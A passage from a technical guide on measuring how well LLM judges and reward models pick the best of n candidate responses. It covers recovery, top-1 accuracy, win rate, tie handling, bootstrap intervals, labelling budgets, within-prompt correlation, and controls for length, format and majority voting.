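Top-1 accuracy is the share of groups in which the judge picks the best candidate. In the example it is 83% at n = 2, 50% at n = 3 and zero at n = 4, against chance levels of 50%, 33% and 25%. Computing it takes more than the sorted weights, because whether a pick is the best depends on the rest of the group. For each response, the tester counts how many others are below it on both judge score and quality. If that count is b, the response is both the judge's pick and the best candidate in C(b, n − 1) groups. Adding up these numbers for all responses and dividing by C(N, n) gives the top-1 accuracy,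 provided no two responses have the same quality.

Top-1 accuracy suits tasks where only the best candidate will do, and references that identify the best response without grading the others, but it counts a near miss as a complete miss. The GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's main benchmark had a top-1 accuracy of 31.6% among four candidates. This is only slightly above the 25% expected by chance, so it looks worse than the judge's recovery of 21.0% of the possible gain. A judge can recover part of the gain by avoiding the worst responses, even when it doesn't find the best one, and it recovers more if it finds the best response on the prompts where that response stands out. In the small pilot with fresh draws from one model, top-1 accuracy was 27.4% and recovery was 2.2%, so the judge barely helped by either measure.

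Win rate against a single draw is

win rate(n) = P(the pick beats a fresh response) + ½ × P(the two tie).

The win rate suits human preference because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. Nakano and colleagues counted ties as half a win, as this formula does. Dropping ties would hide how often selection made no difference. If a pick wins 40 comparisons out of 100, loses 20 and ties 40, the win rate is 60% with ties counted as half a win and 67% with ties dropped.

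A random pick beats a fresh response 50% of the time. The highest possible win rate is n/(n + 1), or 80% at n = 4, because a perfect selector loses only when the fresh response is the best of all n + 1, and each response is equally likely to be the best. Even a good judge's win rate will be well below this maximum when people disagree about which of two decent answers is better.

Win rate doesn't measure how much better the pick is. At n = 3 in the example, the judge's pick beats the left-out response in three cases out of four. A perfect selector does no better, even though the judge's recovery is only 45%, because the 0.6 response, which the judge wrongly prefers, still beats 0.2 and 0.5. A tester who cares about the size of improvements should collect marks, or at least ask people whether a response is slightly or much better.

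### Ties

The formula assumes that the judge never gives two candidates the same score, but many judges do, especially prompted models that use only a few round numbers. Landesberg breaks such ties at random. Many programs instead default to the first tied response in the file, which can bias the result badly. If the file always lists the greedy response first, a judge that gives every candidate the same score will select the greedy response each time, and the judge's measured gain will include any advantage that response has.

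Breaking ties at random adds noise, but the tester can compute the average result exactly by replacing the quality of each tied response with the average quality of its tied group, then applying the weights as before. Suppose the judge in the example had given both the 0.9 and the 0.6 response a score of 8. Both would then count as 0.75, and the curve would be 0.55, 0.708, 0.75 and 0.75. On this prompt, the tie gives a better result than ranking the 0.6 response first, because random tie-breaking picks the 0.9 response half the time.

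### Confidence intervals

A curve computed from 500 prompts would look somewhat different with another 500. Landesberg estimates this variation with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts. Each of 1,000 repetitions draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the statistic. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results is a 95% interval.

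Resampling to get a confidence interval has to be done by prompt, keeping all of a prompt's candidates together, because responses to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together and the judge tends to make the same mistake on several of them. Resampling responses individually would treat 500 prompts with 64 candidates each as 32,000 independent observations, which would make the interval far too narrow.

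Landesberg's 5,000 prompts gave an interval of 18.9% to 23.3% around a recovery of 21.0%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so 500 prompts would give roughly 14% to 28%. Many plausible differences between judges are smaller than that. The tester can compare two judges more precisely by using the same prompts and candidates for both, resampling the prompts repeatedly, and recording the difference between both judges' gains on each resample. Prompts where nothing could be gained then affect both judges equally and drop out of the difference.

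The interval accounts for random variation in which prompts and responses were sampled, but not for errors in the reference, because resampling carries those errors over unchanged.

Picking the best n from the curve also tends to overstate the gain a little, because noise helps determine which point is highest. Aouad and colleagues summarize each judge by the peak of its curve and measure the gain at that peak on the same 128 prompts. With smooth curves the error is probably small. A company deciding how many samples to draw can avoid it by choosing n on half the prompts and measuring the gain on the other half.

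### Why the right-hand end is noisy

At n = N, the only group for each prompt is the whole pool, so the estimate depends on one response per prompt. As n falls, the weight spreads over more responses, as the table shows for a pool of 64. The last column is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is the number of equally weighted responses that would average out noise about as well.

| n | Weight on the top-ranked response | Equivalent number of responses per prompt |
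|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 64 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 48 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 14 |
| 16 | 25% | 7 |
| 32 | 50% | 3 |
| 64 | 100% | 1 |

Even at n = N, each prompt provides one pick, so 500 prompts provide 500 picks. The problem is worse with few prompts. Aouad and colleagues ran their curves up to n = 8,192 with pools of the same size, so the last point on each curve rests on 128 responses out of more than a million. Where responses and marks are easy to get, it is sensible to make N about four times the largest n that matters, which spreads the weight over the equivalent of seven responses per prompt.

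Neighbouring points on the curve share nearly all their data, so the curve looks smoother than its precision warrants. If a few prompts happen to contain a bad response with a very high judge score, all the points at large n will fall together, and the fall will look like a steady trend. Before concluding that quality falls, the tester should draw the confidence interval at several values of n or bootstrap the difference between the peak and the last point.

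### How many responses to label

Everything so far requires a quality mark for every candidate, which takes a lot of work when people do the marking. For 500 prompts with 64 candidates each, the 32,000 marks would take about 2,700 hours at five minutes a mark. The tester can then compute the gain at every n from 1 to 64, along with the headroom, recovery and top-1 accuracy, and can reuse the marks for any number of judges.

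It takes less time to mark only the judge's picks at a few values of n, say 4, 16 and 64, plus one random response per prompt as the baseline. That is four marks per prompt, or 2,000 in all, and about 170 hours. The count falls further if the groups are nested, so that the baseline is the first response, the group of 4 is the first 4 responses, and the group of 16 is the first 16. The judge's pick from each group then has a one in four chance of also being in the next smaller group, where it is the pick as well. On average that leaves 3.25 different responses to mark per prompt, or 1,625 in all.

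A third plan is to mark the responses that carry most of the weight. For n = 16 in a pool of 64, the 12 responses with the highest judge scores carry 98% of the weight, and more at larger n. Marking those 12 and one random response gives the curve from n = 16 upwards. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the missing 2% can shift the estimate by at most 0.02. At n = 8 the top 12 carry only 83% of the weight, so the curve should not extend that far down.

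| Plan, for 500 prompts with 64 candidates | Marks for one judge | Marks for ten judges | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 32,000 | 32,000 | Gain at every n, recovery, top-1 accuracy |
| Top 12 by judge score, and one random response | 6,500 | At most 32,000 | Gain from n = 16 to 64 |
| Picks at n = 4, 16 and 64, and one random response | 2,000 | At most 15,500 | Gain at three values of n |

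The figures for ten judges are upper limits because different judges often pick the same response, which needs only one mark. With more than 21 judges and no overlap, marking the picks would take more work than marking every response.

Marking only the picks makes it impossible to compute recovery and makes the estimates less precise at small n. At n = 4, the estimate would rest on one pick per prompt, while full marking averages over the equivalent of more than twenty responses. At n = 64, both plans measure the average quality of the picks equally well, because both use the same single response per prompt. The gain is still less precise without full marking, because the baseline then comes from one random response per prompt instead of all 64. A company that has already decided to draw 64 samples can make up most of the difference by marking eight random responses per prompt along with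 the pick, which takes 4,500 marks instead of 32,000.

A budget of 2,000 marks could also cover every candidate on 31 prompts. The curve would be complete, but its intervals would be too wide for it to be of much use. Spreading the marks over more prompts is usually better, because the prompts are the independent pieces of evidence.

When people compare responses instead of scoring them, the baseline should be a 65th response that the judge could not pick, so that it is a fresh draw.

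Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on a separate part of their comparison data and used it as the reference for the subset estimator, which gave them a predicted curve without new labels. They checked the predictions against human comparisons, which agreed well up to n = 64. They expected the predictions to become too optimistic at much larger n, because strong enough selection would find responses that both reward models overrate. A tester who copies the method should collect the human comparisons at the largest n the product will use, where the second reward model is most likely to be wrong.

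## Why a judge that agrees with the labels may still gain little

Teams often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted labels over many prompts and responses, and accept it if the correlation is around 0.5. Best-of-n selection with such a judge may still gain almost nothing. Part of the correlation comes from the judge giving higher scores on prompts that tend to get good answers, which doesn't help it choose among answers to one prompt.

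Suppose a test set has an easy question and a hard one, with three responses to each. The responses to the easy question have qualities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the responses to the hard one have 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. A judge gives 90 to every response to the easy question and 60 to every response to the hard one. Its scores correlate with quality at 0.98, but its selection gain is zero because it gives all three responses to each question the same score.

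### Separating prompts from responses

Each judge score is the average score for its prompt plus a residual, and each quality mark splits up in the same way. Selection depends only on the residuals, because adding the same amount to every score on a prompt leaves the pick unchanged. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. The global correlation, which most validations report, combines it with the correlation between the prompt averages:

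global r = √(B × b) × r(between prompts) + √(W × w) × r(within prompts).

B and W are the between-prompt and within-prompt shares of the variance in judge scores, and b and w are the same shares for quality.

In Landesberg's main benchmark, 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance in reference marks lay between prompts. The global correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. By the formula, agreement about prompts contributes 0.41 of the 0.47 and agreement about responses only 0.06. If the judge could not rank responses to the same prompt at all and nothing else changed, its global correlation would still be 0.41. If its within-prompt correlation were perfect, its global correlation would be only 0.63. The weak within-prompt correlation is consistent with the judge's low recovery of 21.0%.

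The formula also shows that the size of the problem depends on the data. Landesberg ran the same analysis on 512 maths problems from the data that Frick and colleagues released. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts. The global correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. Recovery was 30%, higher than in the main benchmark even though the global correlation was lower.

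Researchers who evaluate automatic text metrics make a similar distinction. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) defines an input-level correlation, computed separately for each input and then averaged, and a system-level correlation, computed after averaging each system's scores over all inputs. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, the metrics that looked best depended on which correlation was used. The system-level correlation suits a leaderboard, but best-of-n selection chooses among responses to the same input, so the input-level correlation is closer to what it requires.

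Calibration, which converts judge scores to the scale of the reference marks, doesn't solve the problem. Landesberg fitted an increasing curve to the scores of five judges and raised their global correlation by 23% on average. Recovery hardly changed (−0.3 points), because an increasing curve preserves the order of the scores. When Landesberg also let the conversion depend on response length, global correlation rose by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, but accuracy on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points. Using length broke many ties, but not reliably in favour of the better response.

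### Five judges, and some doubts about the data

Landesberg compared the five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Global r | Within-prompt r | Recovery | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% | 60.7% |

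Global correlation ranks these judges in the same order as recovery does, so it may still be useful for comparing judges on one fixed set of responses. It is much less useful as an absolute standard, because a judge with a respectable correlation can still recover little of the possible gain. In Landesberg's fresh-draw pilot, GPT-4.1-mini had a global correlation of 0.70 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, but it recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain.

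If recovery varies between prompts about as much as in the main benchmark, the 95% interval for the pilot's 24 prompts extends about 30 percentage points on either side of 2.2%. The result is so uncertain that it is compatible both with no gain and with a recovery as high as 30%.

It is also unclear which model produced the scores behind the headline 21.0%. Landesberg names GPT-5, run at temperature 0, but Landesberg and Narayan say GPT-5 did not offer that setting at the time. In their benchmark, which may be the same data, the judge scores came from the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. When Landesberg tested GPT-5 on 40 prompts in a later audit, it recovered 79.8%, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. GPT-4.1-nano may have produced the headline scores, which would explain these discrepancies, but neither work states this. The variance calculation holds whichever model was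 used, but 21.0% is not a safe estimate of GPT-5's ability.

If the reference marks did come from GPT-5, GPT-5.2 may lead the table partly because the two models share preferences. Landesberg acknowledges that the stored marks are proxies for quality. The evidence shows that global and within-prompt agreement can differ widely, but it is weaker on how much people would like the responses any particular judge picks.

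### Ties

In the main benchmark, the judge gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference marks tied in 16.1%. The judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two responses shared the top score 99% of the time. The judge therefore helped mostly by ruling out weaker responses and almost never singled out a best one.

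*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) found the same crowding in a public sample from Landesberg and Narayan's project. The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, gave exactly 0.85 out of 1 to 61% of 480 responses. It gave at least 0.85 to 86% of them, but only 48% had a reference mark that high.

Sood argues that such a judge is better at comparing responses than at measuring them. Among 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, the judge gave both responses the same score in 47% and picked the better one in 22 of the other 26 (84.6%). However, 18 of those 26 pairs included a deliberately bad response. The judge got all 18 right but only four of the other eight, which is no better than guessing. Eight pairs are too few to be conclusive, and Landesberg's larger benchmark is a better guide. There, the judge was right on 67.6% of untied pairs of ordinary responses, but its accuracy fell to 55.2% when ties were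 counted as half right.

Similar problems occur in image editing. In *GenArena* (2026), a vision-language model scored edited images one at a time. It gave both images the same score in 23.5% of pairs, and gave the higher score to the image people liked less in another 18.2%.

A scale with more levels does not necessarily help. Landesberg simulated a judge whose continuous scores spread out along the scale, then rounded them. Rounding to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five lowered it to 40.8%. The real judge's scores were much less useful because it gave so many responses the same few scores.

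### Scoring singly or comparing in pairs

If a judge can tell two responses apart but gives them the same score, asking it directly which is better might reveal the difference. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, with a prompt that allowed a tie only when the responses were indistinguishable. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in a choice between two responses rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs where the single scores had tied but the reference favored one response, the direct comparison nearly always picked a winner and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time.

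About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad response, and these inflate both recovery figures. Results with four candidates were mixed.

| Test | Recovery, single scores | Recovery, pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of 4, 3,741 prompts, most comparisons missing | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of 4, all six comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
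| Best of 4, all six comparisons, GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the two complete audits, comparing every pair of responses did worse than scoring responses one at a time and used more than twice as many tokens. Neither audit is large enough to establish that comparisons are worse. With 100 prompts, the interval extends roughly 15 points on either side of a recovery figure, and with 40 it is wider.

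Part of the improvement may also have come from using a better judge, because GPT-4.1-nano may have produced the single scores in the first two tests while GPT-5 made the comparisons. If so, the last test is the only one in the table in which GPT-5 did both, and single scoring did better there.

A judge forced to pick a winner also has to do so when it has little basis for choosing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score pairs of responses on a 10-point scale and also pick a winner from each pair. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. The judges still picked winners, and on many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

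*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that single scoring matched or beat pairwise comparison on all three of its datasets, which measured traits such as negativity in advertisements. The single-scoring prompts included five examples, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Judging an advertisement's tone differs from judging which answer is better, but the result is evidence against the view that comparison is generally the better method.

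### A simple model of the gain

Suppose that, among responses to one prompt, judge score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Let s be the judge score measured in standard deviations from its prompt average. Then

quality = prompt average + spread × (r × s + √(1 − r²) × z),

where the spread is the standard deviation of quality among responses to the prompt, and z is standard normal noise, independent of s. Best-of-n selection keeps the response with the highest s. Because z is independent of s, it still averages zero among the selected responses. Their average s is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, written m(n) here, so

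selection gain = r × spread × m(n).

| n | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(n) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

A perfect selector has r = 1, so its gain is spread × m(n). Dividing the judge's gain by this leaves r, so recovery equals the within-prompt correlation at every n. Landesberg gives this result as a theoretical baseline.

With a quality spread of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and r = 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 0.031 at n = 4 and 0.070 at n = 64. Going from 4 candidates to 16 multiplies the gain by 1.7, and going from 16 to 64 multiplies it by only 1.3. Raising r from 0.27 to 0.47, the difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini in Landesberg's table, also multiplies the gain by about 1.7.

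The five judges fit the model well. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B had 0.23 and 18.6%. The largest discrepancy was six points, for Claude Sonnet 4, which is within the sampling error expected from 500 prompts. On the main benchmark, recovery was 21.0%, and the model's prediction of 27% lies outside the 95% interval. These comparisons check the formula rather than forecast recovery, because Landesberg computed the correlation and the recovery from the same scores and marks.

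Landesberg also estimates that 25% recovery requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.17 and 50% requires about 0.42. These estimates don't agree with the main benchmark, where a correlation of 0.27 gave only 21.0% recovery. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful at a correlation of 0.4, but the normal model has no such threshold because recovery rises in proportion to the correlation.

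### Where the model breaks

Ties can lower recovery well below r. If the judge's scores aren't normally distributed but average quality rises linearly with the score, the formula for the gain still holds with m(n) redefined as the expected highest of n judge scores, in standard deviations above their mean. For example, if a judge passes 80% of responses, fails the rest and breaks ties at random, a pass is only half a standard deviation above the mean, so m(n) can't exceed 0.5 for any n. If quality is normally distributed, this judge's recovery is 0.48 × r at n = 4 and 0.21 × r at n = 64.

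A judge with the same r that passes only 20% of responses does much better. Its passes are two standard deviations above its mean score, and recovery is 0.95 × r at n = 4 and 0.85 × r at n = 64. Ties among the best responses therefore do much more harm than ties among the worst. In Sood's sample, 86% of scores are 0.85 or above, which is closer to the judge that passes 80%.

For right-or-wrong outcomes, the model is wrong in the other direction. Take a prompt on which half of all responses are right, and a judge whose score is 1 for a right response or 0 for a wrong one, plus normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The within-prompt correlation is 0.45. Numerical integration gives a recovery of about 52% at n = 2, 54% at n = 4, 73% at n = 16 and 85% at n = 64. Recovery rises because a perfect selector has almost nothing left to gain after the first few candidates, while the judge's selections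 keep improving.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) derives that, with normally distributed error, the chance of picking a wrong response shrinks roughly like e^(−√(2 ln n)/σ) as n grows, where σ is the standard deviation of the error and right and wrong responses are one unit apart. Going from 64 candidates to 4,096 multiplies the exponent by only 1.4. Selection keeps helping, but each further improvement takes far more candidates than the one before.

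Correlation can also understate a judge when only one response is right. Suppose the judge gives 90 to the right response and 80, 50 and 10 to three wrong ones. It picks correctly, but its scores correlate only 0.60 with correctness because they vary so much among the wrong responses. This may help explain why Landesberg found a recovery of 86.7% with a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, where most prompts have only one correct response. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, with two candidates each, the correlation was almost the same at 0.62, but recovery was 49.5%.

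The within-prompt correlation is therefore a good first estimate of recovery when quality is graded and scores are well spread, and a rough one otherwise. Under the model, the curve cannot fall when r is positive, because m(n) always increases with n. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did worse beyond 400 solutions, so its errors cannot have followed the model at the highest scores.

### What to try when the curve is flat

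If the candidates have enough headroom, a flat curve means the judge's scores contain little usable information about them. The remedy depends on how often responses tie for the top score, how often the judge is right on pairs it doesn't tie, and how much its score changes when it scores the same response again. The reference marks already collected for the test are enough to check the first two, and the third requires only more judge calls.

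Finer scores are worth trying when ties are common and the judge does well on the pairs it doesn't tie. A prompted judge usually reports only its most probable score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead averaged up to 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A response with 60% on a score of 16 and 40% on 15 gets 15.6, and one with 90% on 16 and 10% on 15 gets 15.9, whereas an ordinary judge would give both 16.

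Kwok and colleagues tested the method on attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, where an ordinary judge scored 27% of pairs as ties. Using 20 probabilities instead of one raised the share of pairs that Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. This modest improvement requires a model that reveals its probabilities or a two-stage workaround.

Averaging repeated scores helps when the judge gives the same response different scores on different occasions. Let ρ be the within-prompt correlation between two separate scorings of the same responses. If the errors in separate scorings are independent, averaging K of them gives

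r(K) = r × √(K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)).

For a judge with r = 0.27 and ρ = 0.5, averaging five scores raises r to 0.35, and no number of scores can raise it above 0.38. With ρ = 0.9, the limit is 0.28, so even unlimited repetition would barely help. The repeated scorings have to use a temperature above zero, or they will agree only because the model repeats itself.

Landesberg averaged five scores per response on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Evidently, breaking a tie by averaging usually did not lead to a better choice. Rescoring only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

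*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used far more repetition, with better results. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and judged them itself. Each solution's score was the average of 50 yes-or-no verdicts, so it could take 51 values instead of two. On one problem from the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer. That solution averaged 0.98, and the best-scoring wrong one averaged 0.76. The most common answer was wrong and appeared 124 times, so a majority vote would have chosen it.

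The method got 97 of 140 reasoning questions right, compared with 75 for a majority vote and 63 for a single attempt. It used 10,000 verdicts per question, before any comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues compared solutions in pairs only when their average scores were within 0.05 of the best. This is sensible because it limits comparisons to cases where the single scores are too close to separate the solutions. They report that leaving this step out substantially understated the method's accuracy on MATH.

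Kwok and colleagues limited the number of comparisons differently. They first compare each candidate with two others, placing it once in each position in the prompt so that a preference for one position tends to cancel out. They then compare every candidate with the few leaders from that stage. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190.

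Before adopting comparisons, a tester can run them twice on the tied pairs, swapping the order of the responses the second time. If the verdicts often change, the judge can't reliably tell the responses apart. If they are stable, the tester can use the reference marks to check whether they are right.

Some errors persist through both repetition and comparison because the judge bases its verdicts on the wrong things. Asking it separate questions about specific requirements may help. Kwok and colleagues found that accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with any one of three criteria and 78.3% with all three. In *FineVerify* (2026), which tested agents that search for answers, detailed checks also picked a correct answer more often on average than one overall score. Asking the judge to reason step by step does not reliably help. Landesberg found that on 300 prompts it lowered accuracy from 39% to 35% and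 used more than 40 times as many tokens.

If a judge is right on only about half of the pairs it doesn't tie, and its scores barely change on repetition, finer scores and averaging won't help. The obvious remedy is a better judge. In Landesberg's five-judge comparison, which used the same prompts and candidates for every judge, recovery ranged from 18.6% to 69.4% depending on the judge. No adjustment to a single judge's scoring changed recovery nearly as much in the complete best-of-4 audits.

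## Checking that a gain comes from judging quality

A selection gain shows that the judge's picks were better than random ones, but not how the judge found them. The judge may have relied on a cue that correlates with quality in this pool, such as length, tidy formatting or the final answer most candidates share. To check, the tester also selects from the same candidates using rules that cannot assess quality: picking at random, or picking the longest response, the response with the highest probability under the sampling model, or a response with the majority answer. The tester reports the judge's gain over the best of these rules alongside its gain over random picking.

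### Selectors that cannot judge

The selection gain is measured against a random pick, and some judges barely improve on it. In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in three ways and used GPT-4-turbo's ranking of the candidates as the reference. The models' top-1 accuracy among four responses was 27.4%, 22.9% and 33.8%, against 25% by chance. Among eight responses from another model, it was 16.0%, 12.8% and 18.2%, against 12.5% by chance.

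Picking the longest response can beat chance without any judge. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) drew eight responses to each prompt and compared the longest with an ordinary response from the same model. Simulated annotators, built from commercial language models, preferred the longest response 57% of the time on technical questions from Stack Exchange, 52% on helpfulness conversations and 48% on the WebGPT questions. Only the Stack Exchange result was statistically significant, and the simulated annotators may favour length.

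A win rate slightly above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a judge recognizes quality. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) ran best-of-n selection with n up to 256 and took win rates above 50% as confirmation that its reward models select high-quality responses. It reports no result for picking the longest response, so its test can't show whether the gains came from judging quality or from favoring length.

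The sampling model computes its probabilities as it writes, so getting them takes no extra computation. The usual score is the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), because the total falls with each extra token and would favour short responses. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that the average did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones on MATH, and that it favoured responses that gave no answer. Their alternative, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform. It separated right answers from wrong ones better, but picking by self-certainty was still less accurate on MATH than taking the majority answer at the same n.

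The majority answer is often the hardest control to beat when questions have short final answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares it with a verifier on questions about videos. The verifier was right 87.2% of the time on one test set, against 79.2% for the majority answer. It tied on a second set and lost by 3.3 points on a third, where the majority answer was right 91% of the time. Selection added less when the verifier was better at answering the questions itself. Having the judge answer the prompts itself is therefore a useful check, because if its own answers are as good as its picks, the candidates contribute little.

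No single control is always the strongest. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results with 32 candidates per prompt, on prompts that had both right and wrong candidates. On Countdown, a number puzzle, picking by probability was right 75.7% of the time and picking the majority answer was right 75.3% of the time. On GSM8K, picking by probability was right 63.1% of the time and picking the majority answer 75.4%.

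The controls need a curve over n, as the judge does, because a comparison at a single n can mislead. The verifier in *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), for example, beat the majority answer with few candidates but roughly matched it with more. For the length and probability controls, the tester sorts the candidates by length or probability instead of judge score and applies the same subset weights. This doesn't work for the majority answer, because the most common answer depends on which candidates are in the group. The tester instead averages over a few hundred random groups of n candidates, drawn without replacement. At n = 2, a majority vote is no better than a random pick, because two different answers tie.

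### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes eight solutions to each of 500 maths problems, and a program checks the final answers.

| Selector | Problems right | Gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 250 | – |
| Longest response | 265 | 3.0 |
| Highest average probability | 270 | 4.0 |
| Majority answer | 300 | 10.0 |
| Judge | 306 | 11.2 |
| Perfect selector | 380 | 26.0 |

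The judge recovers 43% of the possible gain over a random pick, but it scores only 1.2 points higher than the majority answer. Suppose only the judge was right on 38 of the 500 problems, and only the majority answer was right on 32. The standard error of the difference is then about √(38 + 32) / 500, or 1.7 points, so the test doesn't show a difference between the two selectors. Majority voting needs no judge calls, so there is little reason to use this judge.

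The judge chose a right answer on 38 of the 80 problems where the majority was wrong but some candidate was right. It would have missed all 80 if it had merely followed the most common answer, so the tie does not mean that it did.

Similar overall accuracy can hide this kind of difference in real results too. On the GSM8K prompts in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, the verifier was correct 76.5% of the time, about the same as the majority answer. When most candidates were correct, the majority answer was correct 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. When only a minority were correct, the majority answer was correct 19.3% of the time and the verifier about 38%, a figure implied by the published totals.

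Such a judge may be more useful as a supplement to voting than as a replacement. Kang and colleagues rank the N responses by score and give the response at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^p in a vote on the answer. Setting p = 0 gives an ordinary majority vote, and a very large p selects the top-ranked response's answer. Their weighted vote, with responses ranked by self-certainty, consistently beat the ordinary vote on reasoning tasks. A tester can rank by the judge's scores instead, choose p on half of the prompts and measure the result on the other half. If the weighted vote beats the ordinary one there, the judge adds information that the vote lacks.

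### Length and format

Length needs a closer check because reward models' scores often rise with it. Among eight responses to the same prompt, Singhal and colleagues found average correlations between length and judge score of 0.72 on the WebGPT questions, 0.55 on the technical ones and 0.67 on conversations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still reports one case where length and score have an overall rank correlation of 0.37.

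The subset weights give the average length of the judge's picks at every n if the tester puts each response's length in place of its quality mark. A convenient summary is

length share = (average length of picks − pool average) ÷ (average length of the longest response − pool average).

The share is 0 if the picks are no longer than average and 1 if the judge always picks the longest response. If length and judge score are jointly normal within each prompt, the share equals their within-prompt correlation at every n. On the WebGPT questions, ordinary responses averaged 100 tokens and the longest of eight averaged 141, so a correlation of 0.72 implies picks of about 130 tokens. If the share rises with n, length is more strongly associated with the judge's highest scores than with its scores in general, which is a reason to distrust the judge at larger n.

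Long answers may still be good picks, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. To see whether the judge does more than follow length, the tester repeats the selection among candidates of similar length. With 64 candidates per prompt, the tester sorts them by length, cuts them into eight bands of eight and lets the judge pick from each band. The average gain within bands can then be compared with the ordinary gain at n = 8. If the gain drops from 6 points to 1, length explains most of the ordinary gain. When quality rises with length, it also varies less within a band, so comparing recovery is fairer than comparing raw gain.

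When people or a language model compare picks in pairs, testers can keep only the pairs of similar length. *reWordBench* (2025) used this check to test whether a reward model trained for consistency selected better responses than an ordinary one. Among pairs that differed by at most three tokens, the consistency-trained model's picks won 58% and 57% of comparisons in two best-of-n tests. Each test had only 100 to 250 such pairs, so the standard errors were 3 to 5 points and the evidence for an advantage is modest.

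The reference marks can also show whether a judge follows length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) measures a reward model's accuracy separately on pairs where the better response is longer and on pairs where it is shorter. A judge that follows length does well on the first group and badly on the second, though its overall accuracy may look respectable. On the WebGPT data, always choosing the longer response agrees with 55.7% of the human labels. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on those data reached 61.5% on held-out pairs, and 52.6% when they removed the length imbalance from its training data.

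The same methods work for formatting. The tester counts headings, bullet points or bold phrases instead of tokens, and adds a selector that picks the response with the most. On maths and code, the tester can also compare the judge with a random pick among the responses that contain a complete answer. If a tenth of all responses break off and half of the others are right, a random pick is right 45% of the time and a random complete response 50%. A judge could gain those 5 points just by rejecting unfinished responses.

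### Verifiers that score each step

Process reward models are verifiers that score each step of a solution. Best-of-n selection needs one score per solution, usually the product of the step scores, the lowest step score or the last one. The test typically checks only the final answer, so a verifier gets full credit for picking a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step, and is penalized for rejecting such a solution in favour of one with a wrong answer.

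Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared selection with a direct test of step checking. Their selection test used eight responses from a 7-billion-parameter maths model to each problem in seven test sets. The step-level test was ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step or confirmed that there was none. A step verifier's answer is usually the first step that it scores below 0.5, and if there is no such step, it has passed the solution. The benchmark's score is

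F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C),

where E is the share of flawed solutions on which the verifier finds the first wrong step, and C is the share of correct solutions that it passes.

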